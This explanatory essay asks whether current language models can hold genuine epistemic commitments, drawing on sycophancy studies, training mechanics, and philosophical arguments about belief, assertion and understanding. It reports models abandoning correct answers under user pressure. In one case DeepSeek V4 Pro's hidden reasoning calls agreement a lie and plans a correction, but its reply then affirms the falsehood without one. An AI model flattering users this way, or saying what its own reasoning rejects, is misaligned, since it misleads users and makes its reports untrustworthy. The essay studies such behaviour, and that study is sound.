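# Whether Current AI Systems Can Hold Genuine Epistemic Commitments

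## Background: how language models and agents work, and what is being asked of them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies have built chat services on these models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and now also use the models to build agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. All of these systems produce many statements of fact. Someone who holds an epistemic commitment takes a claim to be true, and must then accept what follows from it and either defend it or take it back. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems ever hold such commitments.

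A model's replies alone do not settle whether it is committed to a claim, as a conversation published in September 2026 shows. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 25 turns, with a second language model playing a user who is sure of something false. One of these users believed that traffic lights detect waiting cars through weight sensors in the road. The model being tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, correctly answered that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and at turn 9 it still held to this without concession. At turn 12 the user contradicted it directly, and the model stated the false claim as its own. DeepSeek V4 Pro also writes out some reasoning before each reply, which the simulated user could not see. In its reasoning before the turn 12 reply, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correcting note, but the reply contained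 no such note.

The model may have believed in metal detection throughout the conversation about traffic lights and written otherwise to please the user. It may have come to believe in weight sensors, or stopped having a view. Or it may never have had a belief, and only produced the kind of text a well-informed speaker writes, followed by the kind a worn-down speaker writes. The case is not unusual, since by turn 25 the four commercial models that Tang and colleagues tested had failed on between 65 and 97 of 100 such questions, though they had got only a handful wrong at the start.

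Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, list several reasons other than a missing belief why a model might drop a claim: it might be accommodating the user, following an instruction, supposing something for the sake of argument, uncertain, or losing track of earlier statements. The cases in their transcripts seem quite different from one another. In one, Gemini 3 Pro declared evolution false for the sake of a "partnership" with the user, then withdrew the declaration when the user demanded it again without caveats. GPT-5.2 offered to reason from a flat Earth as a stipulated premise but refused to affirm it as fact, a distinction people also draw.

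A model's wording and its answer sometimes change at different times. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, whether risk factors such as smoking and diabetes raise the danger of a heart attack equally in women and men. It correctly said no and gave reasons. The next message asked it to imagine a family that had lost a mother or sister, and it said yes. To determine the model's answer, Huang and colleagues instead repeated the question after each turn as a bare yes-or-no prompt and measured the probabilities the model gave to the first word. By that measure, the answer changed one turn later than the wording had.

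### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses the example *The cat sat on the*. Given these words, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, including *mat*, *banana* and *aardvark*. In symbols, it computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. A program then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the longer text through the model again. A reply of 300 words takes several hundred of these steps.

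Within each step, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through many layers. At each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model link "it" to "class".

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights from its activations. Talk of "what the model knows" tends to conflate the two. The weights are the network's stored numbers, which training fixes and every conversation shares. The activations are temporary internal states that the network computes while it processes a particular text. One should also consider the context, which is the text the model receives as input when it produces its next words: the company's instructions, the conversation so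 far, and any reasoning the model has written.

Nothing in the traffic-light conversation altered a single weight. Anyone who had opened a fresh conversation with DeepSeek V4 Pro at that moment would very probably have got the correct explanation again. Whatever changed at turn 12 changed in the context, and in the activations the network computed from it. (The same goes for the heart-attack case. Huang and colleagues describe their repeated question as one without the persuasion in view, but some of the conversation must have stayed in the context, or the first answer would simply have come back.)

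A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can measure which answer it favors as well as read its reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tests small open models on multiple-choice questions and takes each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D. The user then objects and asks whether the model is sure. The model replies freely, and the researchers measure the letter probabilities again. If the reply opens with an apology but the correct letter is still the most probable, the paper counts this separately, as agreement in words only.

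### How training shapes a model

A network begins with random weights. In pre-training, engineers feed it text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights after each batch so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Pre-training rewards a good prediction whether the text is an encyclopaedia article, a novel or a conspiracy theorist's blog, so it does not directly train the model to produce true statements.

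Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model can only predict text because it was trained to do so. This inference treats the prediction objective as a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks later training. Rejecting it leaves open whether models believe anything, and finding out requires examining the trained network.

The later training has two main stages. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on example conversations. Then people rate its answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the engineers adjust the model's weights to favour answers with high predicted ratings. This training also gives the model its character as a helpful assistant. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (*Are Language Models Rational?*, 2024) point out that raters can reward truthfulness, which pre-training in itself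 does not. Sokol and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that models tend to agree with users probably because raters also prefer agreeable answers.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no human rater. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass tests. Software marks the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to success. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, found in 2026 that improvements increasingly come from training done after pre-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

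Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text token by token, like any other text, and it influences the answer because it is part of the context. It can contain false starts, checks and plans, including plans that the model does not carry out, such as the correcting note about traffic lights. It does not necessarily record what determined the answer.

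Writing out its reasoning before answering does not necessarily make a model better at holding its position. Tang and colleagues also tested Olmo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons first. On 100 questions with a false premise, Instruct failed on 90 and Think on 88, including 37 that each got wrong at the outset. When the user pushed a stereotype instead, Think gave way more often, in 62 conversations compared with 44 for Instruct.

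### Agents, and what systems can do in 2026

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as web search, a file editor or a command line, and the model writes a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

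A context has a limited length, and a new session starts without the previous session's context. So an agent that needs to remember something in a later session must save it in a file or database and read it back as text. Suppose a coding agent writes a note that a test fails because of a faulty library. A session next week may act on that note with the same weights, but with none of the activations that were present when the agent wrote it.

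Agents became dependable only recently. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the change for programming to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model whose work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was generally right without correction on Willison's everyday problems. A year later, the tasks are much harder. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

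These abilities are uneven, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two models that ranked highest on its capabilities index. Still, the mistakes of 2023 chatbots are not good grounds for doubting that current systems have commitments, because current systems can carry a proof through thousands of dependent steps. Yet models released in the same year can be persuaded to abandon a correct explanation of how a traffic light works.

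### Belief, credence, justification, knowledge

Sokol and colleagues give the example of believing that a friend still lives in Germany. Someone who believes this takes it to be true and so is ready to rely on it, for instance by posting a birthday parcel to Berlin. Hofweber and colleagues add that a belief is judged correct or incorrect by whether it is true. If the friend has left Germany, the belief is defective for that reason alone, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant when one is not. Philosophers have long disputed what else a state needs in order to be a belief, and different theories lead to different conclusions about language models.

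A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers express as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who hasn't heard from a friend in Germany for three years might have a credence of 0.7 that the friend still lives there. Their credence that the friend doesn't live there should then be 0.3.

Justification is whatever supports a belief. If you believe a friend lives in Germany, for example, your justification might be a letter from them last month with a German postmark. A lucky guess is true but has no justification. Knowledge is roughly a belief that is true and well supported. Philosophers agree that it requires at least belief and truth, but disagree about what else it requires.

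Epistemic rationality means having beliefs that fit together, fit the evidence, and change as the evidence changes. Suppose someone believes that a friend lives in Berlin and plans to post a parcel to her there. If the friend writes to say that she has moved to Lisbon, a rational person gives up the old belief and also stops expecting the parcel to reach her in Berlin. It would be a mistake to accept the news and post the parcel to Berlin anyway, or to give up the old belief because a stranger who has never met the friend kept insisting that she lives in Lisbon.

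### Arational or irrational

Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro made that last mistake depends on whether it is the sort of thing that can make it. The relevant sense of "rational" concerns the internal states behind a system's behaviour, and whether those states relate to one another and to the evidence as they should. Hofweber and colleagues set aside a thinner sense, in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do.

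In this fuller sense, something can fail to be rational in two ways. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms of rationality apply to them and they break those norms. A toaster is arational because the norms do not apply to it, so it cannot break them. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is arational, its reversal at turn 12 may be a product defect, but it is not a lapse of reason. If the norms do apply, the reversal was clearly irrational, because the model gave up a well-supported claim when nobody had offered good evidence against it.

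Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models have states such as beliefs, whether norms of coherence apply to those states, and whether the models live up to the norms. The first two of these can go together for most purposes, and the people who build the systems have a practical question to add. That leaves three:

1. Does the system have states to which norms of rationality apply, or is it arational?
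2. If the norms apply, does the system meet them?
3. What changes in training or design would make it meet them better?

Most experiments test whether a system meets the norms, and their results do not directly show whether the norms apply to it. A pocket calculator is perfectly consistent, but nobody counts its answers as rational beliefs. People often contradict themselves, and the norms still apply to them. Millière and Buckner make a related point by distinguishing performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. A model can pass because its training data contained the test, or fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested. So a model that often drops its answer when challenged may still have had a belief, and one that rarely does may have been trained to repeat its first answer.

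The practical question matters even to someone who is sure that the models are arational, because users still need answers that are consistent with each other and do not change merely because a user insists. Such a person would describe success as a more reliable product, without attributing beliefs to it.

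## What an epistemic commitment is and what in an AI system could hold one

Suppose Anna tells a friend that the last train leaves at 11:40. If he relies on this and the train left at 11:10, he has a complaint against her. If he asks how she knows, she owes him an answer. She also can't recommend a midnight train unless she takes back what she said.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language on obligations like Anna's. In his account, people who assert something commit themselves to it and license others to repeat it and to ask for reasons. Anna is committed to 11:40 as soon as she says it, but she is entitled to it only if she has reasons, such as having read the timetable. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People often commit themselves to incompatible claims, and then they have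 to give one up. Brandom describes the parties to a conversation as keeping score of who is committed and entitled to what, so each assertion changes the score.

The blog essay *The Space of Reasons*, by sotto voce, applies this account to AI using the example of a parrot that has learned to say "it's raining" when it rains. The parrot may be perfectly reliable, but it asserts nothing, because it hasn't made itself answerable for anything.

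A liar is committed in Brandom's sense, because Anna is just as answerable for saying 11:40 if she made it up. An epistemic commitment also requires its holder to take the claim to be true. So a system could have the social standing of someone who asserts things and still lack epistemic commitments.

The American philosopher Isaac Levi separates a person's commitments from their performance in living up to them (*The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing*, 1991). On Levi's view, a person who fully believes some claims is committed to everything that logically follows from them. Nobody can fully live up to this commitment, because the consequences are endless and some are very hard to find. Falling short is a failure of performance and doesn't cancel the commitment, just as missing a payment doesn't cancel a debt. The person should still do better where they can, with training or pencil and paper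 if those help.

Levi's distinction makes contradictions harder to interpret. A model that contradicts itself may have no commitments, or it may have commitments and fail to fulfil them. Its response when someone points out the contradiction could help show which, since a committed speaker treats a contradiction as something to repair. But a repair is weak evidence if the model gives way to most complaints.

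### The same words without the commitment

Anna can say "the last train leaves at 11:40" without committing herself to it. While planning a dinner, she might suppose that the last train leaves at 11:40 and conclude that she and her friends would have to skip dessert. She should reason correctly from the supposition, but she can drop it at any time without having been wrong. If she reads the sentence aloud from a sign, she is responsible for reporting what the sign says, and the railway is responsible for whether it is true. If she is an actor saying a scripted line, the audience can't blame her if they rely on it and miss a train. If a friend asks her to guess, she picks the time she thinks most likely and doesn't have to give reasons.

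Accepting a claim for a purpose is closer to believing it. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished the two in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers the matter, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to think or do. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe. Anna might suspect that the timetable is out of date and still accept 11:40 for the evening, because everybody needs one time to plan around. A lawyer can likewise accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial.

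For Cohen, someone who accepts certain premises must also accept what they can see follows from them, whereas someone who believes those premises may simply fail to feel that the consequence is true. An epistemic commitment combines two things that Cohen separates, because its holder takes the claim to be true and is also bound by what follows from it. A system could conceivably be bound in this way without taking the claim to be true. It would use the claim as a premise wherever it was relevant and correct itself when it failed to do so, but nothing inside it would resemble feeling that the claim was true. Such a system would be good enough for many practical purposes. Whether any state of a language model aims at truth, as belief does, is a separate dispute.

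### Obligations between answers

The idea that making one claim commits a speaker to other claims can be formalized, which lets researchers count failures to uphold those commitments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, start from an idea much like Brandom's. Someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France takes on "epistemic obligations" and cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France or that France is a sovereign country.

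When a model M produces output y for input x, Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this a judgment, written M(x, y). A judgment creates a positive obligation when it requires a particular answer to some other question. If M has named Paris as the capital of France and is then asked in a quiz whether Paris is in France, Portugal or Venezuela, it is obliged to answer France. A judgment creates a negative obligation when it only rules an answer out. A model that has rejected a proof as faulty must not offer that proof as its own, but it may offer any other.

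These obligations hold only between compatible questions, meaning that neither prompt contradicts the other's instructions or presuppositions, or supplies new information. This excludes suppositions and theatrical roles, since a sarcastic answer to one question creates no obligation about a sincere answer to the next.

To measure how well a model meets its obligations, take two collections of its judgments, D₁ and D₂, where D₂ has n members. Let k be the number of judgments in D₂ that some judgment in D₁ rules out. The simplest score is 1 − k/n, the share of D₂ that survives. Arkoudas and Batzoglou prefer a curved version, which they call the epistemic stability index:

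ESI = 1 − log(1 + γ·k/n) / log(1 + γ)

With γ set to 5, the paper's value, the index is still 1 for a model that never conflicts with itself and 0 for one that always does, but the first few conflicts lower it more than later ones.

The researchers applied the index to proofs. They gave the model 300 problems, each with premises in propositional logic and a conclusion to derive. For every step, the model had to cite the earlier lines it followed from, at most five, and a program checked whether the step followed from them. Many proofs failed on elementary steps. In one, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding that the train was late from "it was raining or the train was late". When the researchers asked about that inference by itself, GPT-5.2 rejected it and gave the obvious counterexample.

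The researchers then took nine leading models and picked one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error. They asked the model that wrote the step whether it was valid. Every model rejected all of its own faulty steps. The models also rated these questions as easy, with averages below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

| Model | Proofs with a step the model itself rejects, out of 300 | Share | ESI |
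|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou misread the index as a probability. They take GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 to mean that a proof by the model has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with its own verdicts. In fact, 58 of the 300 proofs do, or 19%. The figures differ because the index uses a logarithm. They also conclude that more than half of these models contradict themselves in most of their proofs, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 do.

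The counts may also be too low because the researchers asked only about steps that the checker had already found faulty, and a model might reject some of its sound steps too. The figure for o3 makes it look better than it should, because o3 sometimes gave up and returned an empty proof, which contains no step to reject. But all nine models are older than the best current systems, so these rates may not apply to those systems.

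In Levi's terms, this looks like a failure of performance. The model can identify the step as invalid but fails to use that ability while writing a long proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that human beginners are different: a student who doesn't understand "or" will usually get it wrong everywhere. But the results also fit a less generous reading, in which the model never undertook any commitment and each answer is just a likely continuation of its own context. The index can't distinguish between these readings, because it assumes the obligations exist and counts how often the outputs conflict. A high score isn't always good either, since a model that makes the same mistake in every setting scores well, and it will be harder to get that model to notice the mistake by checking its own work.

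### Whether AI systems can assert

If people undertake commitments by asserting things, it matters whether a chatbot can assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives several reasons to take seriously the idea that it can. Developers fine-tune chatbots to give true and informative answers, and people keep using them because the answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to shift between kinds of speech. A chatbot will produce the sentence about the train as an answer, a quotation from a web page or a line in a story. Users complain about a false answer, but not about a false sentence in a story they asked for.

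Finally, chatbots behave rather like people who assert things. Williams and Bayne wrote in 2024 that advanced chatbots, to an impressive degree, defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting them, and withdraw them when someone shows that they lack support. The point about withdrawing claims now looks too generous, because in Tang and colleagues' conversations the models of 2026 withdrew many correct claims that nobody had shown to lack support.

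Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current systems cannot assert. On their account, a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement, since its function is only to continue text. A fine-tuned model may meet the first but fails the second. *Chatting with Bots* breaks their notion of sanction into three conditions. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and perhaps the second, because human ratings shape their training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

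They defend the last condition with an imagined thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. Its users track its credibility and it responds to their reports, yet hardly anyone would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* puts the underlying idea in everyday terms, saying that someone who asserts a thing in public should stake some reputation on it.

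In reply, Williams and Bayne point to small children. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has only a loose grasp of many words, and loses little if she turns out to be unreliable. They call what she does proto-assertion, a stage on the way to full assertion, and they put chatbots in roughly the same category. They exclude the thermometer because it understands nothing and can't explain or defend its readings. If it had those abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing.

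The toddler example works well against the demand for full understanding, which children acquire by degrees, but less well against the condition about interests. A toddler will grow into someone who minds being thought a liar, while a chatbot could come to understand every word it produces and still have nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn can also agree that toddlers don't quite assert yet, so the example doesn't settle the dispute over whether a speaker needs to have something at stake.

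Perhaps being open to challenge is enough for a speaker to hold an epistemic commitment. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, considers a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that the chatbot may answer with a flat yes or no only if a certificate sets out the grounds in a form that auditors can check and the public can contest. This would give listeners a way to hold a claim to account, which is much of what they want from sanctions, without assuming that the chatbot minds being sanctioned. But the rule only covers when a machine may give a flat answer, and a system could follow it without taking anything to be true.

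Intention is another obstacle. In Paul Grice's classic account of meaning, a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of why the hearer believes. Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that current chatbots have no such intentions and follow no linguistic conventions, so their outputs are literally meaningless on most theories of meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the same conclusion.

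Williams and Bayne answer that models may have states that function partly as intentions do. They cite experiments in which researchers found compact internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or stop the task by changing those states. They also suspect that Grice's conditions are too demanding even for ordinary adult conversation. The experiments give only partial support, since a state that switches on translation is very different from an intention to make somebody believe something. The traffic-light conversation is more directly relevant to Bernard Williams's condition. In it, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreeing a lie and then agreed, which looks like deciding to say what one doesn't believe, though its written reasoning may not show what produced the reply.

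Mallory uses make-believe to explain how people can learn so much from the outputs if the outputs mean nothing. In a game where a banana serves as a dagger, players imagine a stabbing, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, users imagine that a character has answered them, and the text on the screen determines what they should imagine. People can learn about the real world through such games. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns roughly where it is, though Italy isn't a boot. On Mallory's account, people who use pocket calculators also pretend to ask them questions, and they gain real knowledge because the machines are reliable.

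In Mallory's view, the difference between a calculator and a modern chatbot is that the chatbot makes the pretence more convincing. Williams and Bayne find this hard to accept because chatbots seem closer to human speakers in ability as well as appearance. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* adds that a chatbot replies to what its user writes, which a fictional character like Frodo cannot do. But an improvising actor can reply too, so this shows only that somebody or something is producing the replies. A perhaps more serious difficulty is that many people who follow a chatbot's medical advice don't seem to be pretending. Mallory grants that some users are mistaken rather than pretending, but the theory works only if they are a minority.

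A company might be the one making the assertions, with the chatbot as its messenger. This view is modeled on a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request even though she speaks for him. The view seems right for a police system that issues traffic fines in the department's name. But Williams and Bayne say it fits a general-purpose chatbot badly, because nobody at the company has decided what the chatbot will tell a particular user about trains.

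### What the holder would be

So far "the chatbot" has referred to several different things, and whether anyone can sanction the speaker depends on what the speaker is. A user's correction affects only the conversation in progress, while a rater's low mark may change the weights of a later version, after that conversation has ended.

The weights are the obvious candidate, since they are what a company trains and names, but they are hard to treat as the holder of a commitment because the same weights serve thousands of conversations at once. They may be used to explain vaccination in one and write a villain's speech in another. The hardware has a similar problem, since one machine serves many users and different machines may produce successive replies in a single conversation.

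The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that people are talking to virtual entities, each tied to the memory thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Amazon's shopping cart, which runs on servers around the world and isn't identical to any of them, but is real enough to hold a customer's shopping. Chalmers credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it really does. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that his account settles the mechanics but leaves out the experience of talking to such an entity.

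The conversation has a clear advantage as the holder of a commitment because it is the smallest thing that a user can challenge and that can take a claim back. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also defends it on the grounds that attention lets the processing of each new token draw on internal states from earlier tokens, so more than the visible text connects the parts of a conversation. However, a program could delete those states and recompute them from the text, so it is debatable how much they add to the transcript. The philosopher Jonathan Birch is unconvinced by any candidate of this sort. Keeling and Street (2026) report his objection that several models may share the work of producing one character in one conversation, so no single entity with a mind lies behind it. The shopping cart example is a fair reply about whether such a thing can exist, but nobody thinks that a shopping cart has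 a mind, so the reply doesn't show that a conversation has one.

Users usually think they are talking to a character, such as Claude or Siri. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part while keeping many possible parts open at once, and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model can output the claim that it has thought of an object without having chosen one. When it later names an object that fits its answers, a second run from the same point may name a different object that fits them equally well. The character therefore claims to have something in mind when nothing in the system corresponds to that claim. This would not apply to a model that first wrote its choice into its context.

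Characters have turned out to be less fluid than this suggests. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to particular sets of dispositions. *Where is the Mind?* uses them to propose two further candidates: the persona within one conversation, and the persona a model sustains across all its conversations. Mallory, by contrast, considers the character fictional and holds that it can survive a complete change of software, as Siri has.

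The last candidate is the deployed product, which includes the weights, the company's instructions, the tools and any memory it saves between conversations.

A case from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to play human professionals, then asked it whether it was a large language model. It said that it was, and that it was also an engineer who specialised in optimising systems. When they altered its activations to push it away from its usual assistant persona, it said that it was not a language model.

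If the weights hold the commitment, they gave both answers, because the researchers changed only the activations. The weights are then committed to a contradiction or, more plausibly, to neither answer. If each conversation holds its own commitment, there is no contradiction, just as there is none when two people disagree. One conversation was right about what it was talking from, and the other was wrong and should withdraw its answer if the user shows it evidence.

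The verdict is almost reversed for the character. The character is a human engineer, not a language model, so "no" is the correct line and the first answer broke character. An actor who says the correct line hasn't made a mistake about the real world, and unless characters can hold beliefs themselves, nobody here has made a commitment.

Suppose a company sells an assistant built on Llama, and the assistant gives the first answer on Monday and the second on Tuesday. If the product holds the commitments, it has contradicted itself. A customer can hold Monday's answer against it, as Anna's friend could hold 11:40 against her, and it owes a retraction of one of the answers. It can find the conflict and retract if it saved a note of Monday's conversation. If it saved nothing, it still owes the retraction but has no way to discover this.

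## The arguments that language models only imitate understanding

Anything that holds a commitment must understand what it is committed to. Suppose Anna has memorized the sentence "the last train leaves at 11:40" in a language she doesn't speak. She can say it to a passenger, but she can't tell that it rules out a midnight train. According to several well-known arguments, language models are permanently in Anna's position.

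### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book (*Minds, Brains, and Programs*, 1980). People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. Searle reads no Chinese, but the book explains in English which characters to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands nothing. He later put the argument as three premises:

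1. A program manipulates symbols only according to their form.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to produce contents.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. For a language model, the rule book would contain the weights and instructions for the arithmetic, which a person could in principle do on paper.

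Hardly anyone disputes Searle's premise that minds have contents. His first premise, that programs are purely formal, is true of a program as written down, but a running program, like a brain, is a physical process in which some states cause others. Searle agreed that brains are machines that think. He held that they think because of causal powers that no program has merely by being a program, but he never explained in much detail what those powers are.

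Searle uses the room to support the third premise. The best-known reply is that he is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But he would have two sets of abilities that are barely connected. He could answer a question in Chinese about earthquakes and then have no idea, in English, what the question had been about. So what he can report in English is poor evidence about what the rules produce. This reply leaves open the possibility that the system understands Chinese, but gives no reason to believe that it does. Because Searle stipulates that the room performs perfectly, no test result can refute or support his argument.

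### The lookup table

Ned Block, another American philosopher, imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length (*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, 1981). It looks up the conversation so far and prints the next stored line. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. So passing the test doesn't prove intelligence, and we also have to look at how a machine produces its answers.

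Nobody could build Block's table in practice. If each token had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle, so this doesn't damage it, but it does mean that a language model can't be such a table. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Block's conclusion is still a good reason to look inside the models.

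### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (*Climbing towards NLU*, 2020) imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. But when the other islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, the octopus is lost, because it can't connect the words to any objects. The argument behind the story has three premises:

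1. Understanding a language means linking its forms to something outside the language.
2. A model that learns from text alone receives only forms.
3. Nobody can learn the link from forms alone.

This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read them.

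Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the second premise no longer fits many current models, which also process images. They direct most of their other replies at the third premise. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. The chain needn't be direct. A barometer carries information about a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both. But this standard makes representation quite easy to achieve, since even a barometer meets it, and nobody thinks that a barometer understands storms.

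Goldstein and Levinstein's more interesting reply is that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, an early text-only model. After seeing examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could also find the right codes for shades of blue. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other, so a few examples were enough to place the rest. But colour codes are also text, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone can't settle what a word refers to, because different things can have the same structure.

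Bender and Koller also use the octopus story to predict that a system with no access to the world will fail when a practical question is new enough. That prediction has not held up well. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa gives the example of stacking a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass. Language models put them in a workable order, though the question is presumably new to them. Bender and Koller could reply that such a model still doesn't know what a marble is, and a stacking puzzle can't settle whether it does.

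### Parrots and memorisers

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot." It argues that a language model is trained only to predict the next word, so it learns only which words tend to go together, and its output therefore has no meaning behind it.

The premise about training was accurate for the models of 2021 but is now out of date, and inferring what a system learned from its training objective repeats the redescription fallacy. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also attribute this inference to misconceptions about how optimisation works. Natural selection selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals that can do much besides reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of predicting the next word in a physics textbook, where some grasp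 of physics would help. Learning to predict text could therefore lead a network to model the world, but experiments are needed to find out whether it ever does.

A related charge is that models pass tests because they have memorised the answers. If so, small changes to a question should cause failures, and sometimes they do. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Ullman (2023) in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that this person would expect chocolate. It often gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent, even though the person could see the popcorn. Later researchers removed many of these errors by spelling out what a transparent bag lets people see, so the model may have lacked knowledge of transparent bags more than an understanding of beliefs.

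Networks do memorise, but some later learn a rule. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new ones too. Researchers examined its weights and found that it had dropped the memorised answers and now added numbers by placing them around a circle and rotating.

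### The network that learned Othello

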